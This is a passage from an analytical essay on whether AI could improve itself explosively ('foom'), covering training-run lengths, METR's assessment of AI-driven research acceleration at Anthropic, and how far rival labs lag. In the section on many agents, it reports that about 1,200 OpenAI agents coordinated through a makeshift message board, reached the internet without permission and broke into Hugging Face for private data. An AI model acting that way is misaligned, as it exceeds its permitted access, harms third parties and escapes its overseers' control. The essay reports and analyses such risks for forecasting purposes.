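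In the example with a one-month floor, growth speeds up for about ten months, making the AI 32 times as capable. Most of the improvement comes afterwards, when its ability doubles every month. This assumes that each round multiplies ability by the same factor, which Ord finds plausible but does not show. If each round instead added only a fixed amount, growth would be linear once the floor was reached.

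Even if each round were shorter than the last, that alone would not show where the rounds would stop or whether growth would run away, because both depend on later rounds. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent. In many economic models, this pattern would count as the start of a singularity, but if it continued, ability would never become infinite.

A singularity in some measure of ability could also be harmless. An AI that reaches 100 per cent reliability on a set of tasks has an infinite average time between mistakes on them, but it may still be bad at everything else. Ord also warns that progress can be dangerous without following an unusual curve. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

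### How long the rounds take now

The feedback loops that could improve AI differ enormously in length.

| What improves | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| The scaffold around a model | Seconds to hours |
| An existing model, through post-training | Far less than a pretraining run |
| A newly pretrained model | Three months or more for the training alone |
| The stock of chips | Years |
| The machines that print chips | Decades |

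The fast improvement loops change the least about an AI system, and even these are slowed by the need to test each change. One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment took roughly four hours. The slowest loops, which require building more compute, are getting slower. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each further tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it. If recent trends continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

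Pretraining has also been getting longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, probably by about 2027, because a company that trained for longer would do better to start later with newer methods and chips.

Release dates can make new generations of AI seem to arrive faster than they do. Epoch AI's list of models that set new records on its capabilities index includes GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Pro just four weeks later, on 5 March. But OpenAI took 13 months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026.

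These gaps between releases don't measure generation time. If pretraining takes three months and two releases are four weeks apart, the second model must either share its pretraining with an earlier model or come from a run that began before the first release. Companies also use new models in their own research before releasing them. Work on a model can start long before its predecessor comes out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as the product of years of research. To measure generation time, a company would have to record when each model began contributing to research and when a model it had helped build replaced it there.

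The best public record of pretraining doesn't include those dates. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published figures for how well OpenAI's models, before any post-training, predict text from the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Either shorter rounds or larger gains from rounds of the same length could cause this. The data show each model's error against its release date, which isn't enough to tell which happened.

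### Spending efficiency on speed

A company that finds a way to train with half the compute can train a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in half the time. Companies have mostly chosen better models. In their Forethought article, Eth and Davidson argue that companies would choose faster training during an intelligence explosion, because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished.

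Epoch AI's nine-month limit on training runs comes from a trade-off. If a company wants the best possible model by a certain date, starting the run earlier gives it more computing time but means using older methods and chips. The best length for the run is 1/*g* years, where *g* is the continuous growth rate of methods and chips together. If methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, *g* is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. If methods improved ten times as fast, *g* would be about 11.3 and the best length would be about a month.

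Eth and Davidson also suggest that if training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of three to shorten its training runs and the remaining factor of ten to make its models more capable. They say runs could eventually approach zero length as long as each is somewhat faster than the last. That isn't quite right, because runs of 3, 2, 1⅔ and 1½ months, continuing in the same pattern, would never fall below one month. Ord grants that repeated gains of this kind would produce a singularity if they could go on forever, but he expects training time to reach some minimum.

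In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimated how much this trade-off would slow the acceleration. Without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because the company uses one of the doublings to halve the length of its training runs. So the acceleration takes only about 20 per cent longer. The delay is proportionally larger if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number needed to two.

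Davidson's simulation gives a much longer delay. It begins when AI has just automated all AI research and software is improving about ten times as fast as it was in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before modelled efficiency becomes infinite.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
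| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The middle row has the same rate of acceleration as the earlier worked example with *r* = 1.5. The bottom row also assumes a much faster start, with the first doubling taking about two weeks. Even then, the explosion takes more than three months if the company has to retrain its models.

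The two estimates differ because the 20 per cent figure is based on companies gradually shortening their training runs as research speeds up, whereas in the simulation full automation arrives while runs still take 30 or 100 days. Forethought concludes that the more sudden the automation, the more retraining slows the progress that follows. This counts against the foom scenario, in which AI is supposed to improve before anyone has had time to adjust.

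Davidson calls the analysis rough, and it could underestimate or overestimate the speed of progress. The simulation leaves out better scaffolds, other post-training improvements and more efficient ways to run a model, all of which could speed up research without a new pretraining run. But it also assumes that the company can keep training one model continuously, whereas a new design usually means starting again from random weights. And it assumes that the chips can share the work of a shorter run efficiently. Training adjusts the weights in a long series of steps, each of which depends on the one before, so adding chips shortens training only up to a point.

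### Skipping pretraining or overlapping the runs

A company can also improve the same pretrained model many times. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single post-training improvement often raised performance in a particular area as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as an increase of about 100-fold. Several such improvements could add up to a large gain in capability without any new pretraining. Chan and colleagues consider this a possible way to avoid long training runs, but say it is unclear how much improvement it can produce.

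Pachocki argues that methods other than pretraining mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. On this view, post-training can quickly bring out ability that a model already has, but each model has a limited amount. Pachocki has seen far more of the evidence than outsiders have, but reinforcement learning might still teach a model things that pretraining did not. Reaching superintelligence within weeks through post-training would require today's models, or ones like them, to already contain most of what a superintelligence needs.

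Overlapping training runs produces models more often but does little to shorten the time between generations. Suppose a company starts a new three-month run every month. After the first three months, it finishes a model every month. But the second and third runs are already under way when the first model is finished, so the first run that model can help plan from the start is the fourth, which ends three months later. A generation therefore still takes at least three months. The company could shorten this a little by using finished models to change the data or methods of runs already in progress.

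Researchers, human or AI, can look for better methods while a model trains, so a generation can take less time than research and training would take one after the other, though it still takes at least as long as the training.

### What a rise within weeks would need

An AI that needed ten generations to become superintelligent in three weeks would have only about two days for each, including design, experiments, training and tests. Cutting a three-month training run to two days requires a 45-fold gain in efficiency, or between five and six doublings, and none of that gain would make the model more capable. If training efficiency doubles every four and a half months, as Chan and colleagues estimate, a gain that large would take about two years. At ten times that pace, it would take two and a half months. Unless training runs are already very short when AI takes over the research, AI could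 reach superintelligence within weeks only after months of visible acceleration.

Fewer generations would be enough if each one brought a much larger improvement. In the extreme case, one three-month training run could produce a superintelligence, and the whole improvement would become visible the day the company switched it on. There is no sign of such jumps in recent models. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, the record on Epoch AI's index rose by about 8.5 points in five steps, none larger than three points. This is only weak evidence about future generations, because companies release intermediate versions, which may spread a generation's full gain over several smaller steps.

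An AI could also reach superintelligence within weeks if better scaffolds and post-training were enough without new pretraining, or if a new kind of AI took very little time to train. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to finish training in a couple of weeks. Three weeks would still allow only one full training run, so his fastest scenario depends on the new algorithm being extremely good from the start, or on developers improving it without restarting training.

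Companies could check whether their own rounds are getting shorter, and might notice a change before it had much effect on what their models can do. Ord suggests that governments require frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A fall from months to days would remove one of the main obstacles to foom, even if each new model were not yet much better than the last.

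## What AI has done so far to the speed of AI research

The fourth assumption behind foom is that the returns to AI research do not shrink too fast. Estimates of r test this only indirectly, because they come from years when people did nearly all the research, whereas AI now does a good part of it. If the assumption holds, the first sign should be that companies improve their models faster than before, without a matching increase in chips or staff.

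### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how AI has changed the speed of AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to many of its internal records for the assessment. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working on it full-time from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

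The records also covered models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR learned when most employees could first use each of these models, which is more informative than a release date because a model can help build its successor before the public has heard of it. METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that software can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

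The published part of the case depends on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using unpublished evidence too | About 2 times |

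The interval in the first row understates the uncertainty because it accounts for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how task difficulty varies. Different assumptions about difficulty produce the range in the second row, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 would be the misleading number.

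METR was much more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute, the usual reason for a jump in ability. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled, that would mean everything except AI raised it by only about a fifth. But the 80 per cent is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the cause. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The company may also have had more chips for experiments, which METR's conclusion about training compute does not rule out.

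AI was mostly helping people rather than replacing them. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. METR understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but employees described "signs of life".

METR also saw no shortage of compute or data that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, according to Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. That would be important evidence about the fourth assumption, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several bottlenecks.

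Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. The kinds of evidence METR said it could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check.

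METR disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also noted that criticising the redactions could cost it access to companies in future. Its researchers do not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These are good reasons to take METR's judgement seriously, but anyone who has only the public numbers should put less weight on "twice as fast" than METR does.

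### What Anthropic had already told the public

Whether the pace has doubled matters for Anthropic's safety policy as well as for the theory. The policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic crosses it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than double. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that calling this "roughly two" would have told readers more.

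METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it judged that those models could plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already, and that the public report understated the acceleration. In an amended filing for its share sale on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

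Anthropic's earlier evidence was much weaker. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which relied on a survey of staff who used its models. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. By the autumn, METR's work at the company focused mainly on that possibility.

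### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Companies' own figures on code are far more dramatic than METR's. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but said this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. By the third quarter the figure was over 45 times the 2024 level, and in September Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026).

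Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold increase could mean for research. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day writing code and the other half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If every piece of research needs the two in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double the researcher's output, because the other work would take as long as before. In this extreme case, the researcher would also have no use for more than twice as much code, so most of the code produced after an eightfold increase would be unnecessary.

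Kwa thinks coding and other research work can partly replace each other. For example, a researcher might run ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. In a common formula for this, research output is the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of other work. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that the result hardly changes if the two kinds of work are somewhat easier or harder to swap. If they are harder to swap, AI must have sped up coding even more to produce that much code, which frees more time for other work.

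The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote about 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's colleagues objected that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains has little value, the real increase is nearer 2.5-fold. The formula then gives only about 1.6. Kwa, allowing for some of this, estimated that coding agents made researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

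Research as a whole speeds up less than researchers' productivity, because experiments still need chips. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Greenblatt in which the pace of research rises with researchers' productivity to the power of 0.55. Making researchers 2.8 times as productive then speeds up research only about 1.8 times, and doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold increase in productivity. Applying the same two steps to a 45-fold increase in code gives researchers who are 6.7 times as productive and research that is 2.8 times as fast. That is well above METR's central estimate, so much of the newest code probably adds little to research. Some of it will be for products such as Claude Code, which bring in customers but don't make the next model better.

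Google DeepMind's experience suggests that AI can write most of a company's code without much changing the pace of its research. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment.

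A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a lot changed in between or Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely to mean any help from AI. The October report is the better evidence because it came with measurements.

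Anthropic has also tried to measure the share of its research that AI leads, which is more directly relevant to the foom scenario. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, so the ratings may reflect those models' blind spots. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter was, which won't be true if companies automate the easiest tasks first.

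### Longer tasks and better predictions

METR uses time horizons to measure what models from different companies can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In 2025, METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. Models released that year pointed to a doubling time of about three and a half months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The post also warns that the tasks are mostly coding, which companies focus on disproportionately.

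*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At the old rate, they would have reached only about seven hours.

Time horizons are growing much faster than the original trend, but their doubling time in late 2026 was about the same as the estimate from 2025 models. AI took over a large share of coding in the meantime, and a strong feedback loop would probably have shortened the doubling time. The similar estimates are only mild evidence against such a loop, because METR changed its tasks, neither estimate is precise, and nobody knows whether going from 13 hours to 26 is as big a step in intelligence as going from one hour to two.

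OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, the error its models make in predicting text before any post-training, points the other way. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, it falls more in nine months than it did in the previous three years. Under standard scaling laws, the decline should have slowed.

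*gw's Shortform* (2026), posted on LessWrong, argues for a much less exciting explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. According to gw, the company then fixed the problem, applied two years' worth of ordinary human research at once, and used the chips it had accumulated to make a few quick increases in size. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model that came out around the time of the break as the result of two years of research. On this account, the loss fell sharply because OpenAI was catching up, and it should soon go back to falling slowly. The explanation fits the timing well, although gw doesn't claim to have proved it.

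Loss also measures only part of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. Conversely, OpenAI's loss has broken its trend while the Epoch Capabilities Index has not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output, so one that predicts text better may gain less from writing out a longer chain of reasoning.

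Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, knew that publishing the record would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but he argues that the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Loss therefore can't be used to determine whether research as a whole has become faster.

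### One speed-up or a loop that keeps accelerating

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, the speedup might be a one-time gain, like that from a better microscope. Progress would then continue at the higher rate, and automating code would add no more speed once there was no code left to automate. Alternatively, each new model might make research faster than the last one did, so that the pace keeps rising, which is the feedback loop an intelligence explosion requires.

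Over a single year, a one-time jump in pace is very hard to tell apart from a steady acceleration. AECI has recently been rising by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times its earlier rate of about 15. If one company's pace jumps to 29 points a year and stays there, while another's climbs steadily from 20 to 38 over the same twelve months, both gain 29 points. The gap between them is largest halfway through the year, at a little over two points. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on the public version of the index, with an uncertainty range almost seven points wide.

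A third possibility is that one unusually good model raised the scores and the trend then carried on as before. Anthropic's public models alone could support this, with the jump at Claude Mythos. But the newer unreleased models stay further above the old trend than a single jump would explain. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. The user also suspects that two of the unreleased models are versions of ones the public already had, which would mean the chart has fewer independent points than it seems to.

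Another explanation gives AI assistance almost no role in the speedup. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, when companies were starting to train models to reason by reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in 2024, but it did by about the same amount in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning later. If AI assistance had produced a second doubling on top of the first, the frontier should now be advancing four times as fast as it did before 2024, but it is not.

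This is a good argument about the start of Anthropic's acceleration, and METR agrees that factors other than AI were probably important then. It is weaker about October 2026, by which time METR thought AI was responsible for most of the extra speed. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that judgement.

### If the acceleration compounds

Ajeya Cotra considers the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that a doubling of overall progress must reflect a far larger increase in the speed of researchers.

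AI progress comes from both more training compute and better methods. Compute is not growing any faster, so any speedup must come from methods. If each used to contribute half, methods must now improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, making discoveries three times as fast with no extra chips takes nine times the research labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and gives a range of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed today is higher still, perhaps ten times.

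Cotra notes that the tenfold figure matches informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who reported on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and such self-reports can be wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The tenfold figure also depends heavily on the assumption that researchers and chips matter equally.

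The last of Cotra's steps bears directly on the fourth assumption. The human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so if ideas are getting harder to find, AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at the doubled pace. Steady progress at that pace would therefore be a sign that AI's contribution is growing, but only fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of the work.

Cotra's "naive extrapolation" is that if AI's acceleration of AI research compounds, it will lead to superintelligence within a year. A simple series shows how such a forecast can work. Anthropic has just made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in twelve months. If the next two years' worth took six months, the two years' worth after that took three, and so on, halving each time, eight more years of progress would fit into a little over eleven months. But the third step would last only six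 weeks, half as long as a three-month training run, and the fourth only three weeks. Either training would have to become much shorter or the gains would have to come from scaffolds and post-training. The series also assumes that each step speeds up the next by as much as the last one did, which is disputed.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the assessment strong evidence that companies will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. He divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings imply about each.

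Davidson changed his mind most about the first stage, in which more capable models supply more research labour. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, and the useful labour they supplied grew far more than he would have expected from that.

In the second stage, extra labour has to increase the total amount of research, which it may not do if there are too few chips to run the experiments. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra researchers barely help unless compute grows faster as well. It is little evidence for or against the more moderate view that limited compute will cap the speed of research at several times today's pace. If the cap were five times, ten years of progress would take two years, which would be an enormous change but far slower than foom. The assessment also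 doesn't show how many of Anthropic's recent improvements would have worked without larger training runs. Davidson made only a minor update at this stage and still considers compute bottlenecks very plausible.

The third stage is the return on research, meaning how much better models get for a given amount of effort. Davidson thinks it may be a little stronger than he had believed. He argues that sceptics who accept that progress has doubled, but doubt that AI is responsible, must conclude that research has become more productive, unless Anthropic greatly increased its hiring or its experiments. Higher productivity would also strengthen the loop. This argument is weaker if nostalgebraist is right, because a company can adopt reasoning only once. The gain from it would raise the return on research for a year or two without making the next discovery any easier.

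Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way". A second year of data would be far more informative. If the two imaginary companies carried on as before, the steady one would have gained 58 points by October 2027 and the other 76, a gap too large to explain as noise. But by then the index may no longer measure progress well, because Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of its benchmarks.

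## Whether one system or one company could pull far ahead

METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies only to Anthropic. If no other company sped up, Anthropic's AI would eventually pull far ahead of the rest, as the fifth assumption behind foom requires. But rivals copy the leader, so to pull ahead it has to improve faster than they can copy.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Yudkowsky pictured a single program growing more intelligent. A company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once, and each copy can use only what it learned in training, what it has read since, and what the other copies send it.

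In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). That is 880,000 hours of work, about as many hours as 440 people work in a year.

Whether these agents count as one system or ten thousand makes little difference to foom. Yudkowsky's definition covers one system or one project, so a company whose copies all work towards the same goal would qualify. The distinction matters more for control, because copies with separate jobs may start acting together. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work separately on hacking tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging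 Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information.

Having many copies of an AI system isn't the same as having one much more intelligent system. Copies help most when a problem splits into parts and a computer can check the answers, as with a mathematical proof. They also tend to share blind spots, as the four Claude agents did when they all built on the same dataset.

### How close the competitors are

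The leading companies were very close in late 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous record was 169. Epoch AI had found in September that the record was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point lead was worth about four months of progress. That lead lasted roughly a week. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that by 17 November OpenAI's new model was about level with Anthropic's at the top of the index. OpenAI's model must have been nearly finished when Anthropic released its own.

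In an October issue of the same newsletter, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166, three points below the leaders at the time.

Which company leads also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first. But in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and biology, though they called it bad at software engineering. A model that led only in law or finance would have little advantage in building its successor.

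The gap is wider for open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at a level Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

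Open models lag further in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a version of the ECI for hacking and defence. The best closed models had reached that level six to seven months earlier and had since risen to 171. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months for the previous GLM model, down from a gap of six to ten months.

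Such gaps can close quickly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on several important benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not all measure hacking ability, so Amodei may still have been right.

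### Why public scores may mislead

Public tests may understate how far behind the followers are, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions.

Companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners two weeks before the public got it, and METR studied Anthropic models that nobody outside the company could use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached each score earlier with private models. If Anthropic keeps a model to itself for three months and Moonshot publishes at once, a three-month gap between their public releases means a real gap of six months. But if two companies hold their models back for equally long, the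 public gap roughly matches the real one.

So far, the public scores show no company pulling far ahead. OpenAI held the ECI record in March 2026. If Anthropic really has doubled its pace since October 2025, that has only brought it level with OpenAI. OpenAI's pretraining record suggests that it may have sped up too.

### How rivals get hold of an advance

Hanson expected AI projects to share their improvements, and they now do so in several ways, often unwillingly. The most complete way is to publish a model's weights, which lets anyone with enough chips run or retrain it. A developer can still limit what the released model can do. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that attack flaws in software) before releasing the weights.

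Methods spread even when no one publishes weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length, several companies released similar models within months. One was DeepSeek, whose R1 may have needed only a tenth as much training compute as o1, although the figure for o1 is largely a guess. Researchers also take ideas with them when they change employers.

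Hearing that an approach works may sometimes be enough for a rival to catch up. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of a stronger result, which Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). Whichever account is right, neither company was alone in the field for long.

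A follower can also train its model on a rival's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude. One of them, MiniMax, may have collected 100 billion tokens. Researchers used about 4 billion tokens to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models. The smallest of these scored 84 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97, but 34 per cent on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that this method could cut the compute a follower needs by several times across a broad range of abilities.

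American companies want the government to regulate this practice, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026), and they have strengthened their defences against it. The Chinese commentator She Zongming argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved despite those defences, so Chinese progress can't all come from copying. Moonshot attributes the gains mostly to more reinforcement learning, which supports the argument, but outsiders can't check what data the company used.

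Theft would be the fastest way for a rival to catch up. Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fit on a single hard drive at one byte each. If leading closed models are of similar size, a thief could take years of a company's work in one file, without needing the company's methods or a training run.

### What holds the followers back

A leader can block several of these routes by keeping its best model inside the company. Rivals then can't train on the model's answers and may not even know that it exists. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to do this more. The leader loses sales, but it may accept that loss if the model is doing most of the company's research.

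Chips are much harder to copy than ideas. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI doubts that better methods, copied ideas and training on a rival's outputs can together make up for a tenfold gap in compute, partly because the richer companies can copy the poorer ones too.

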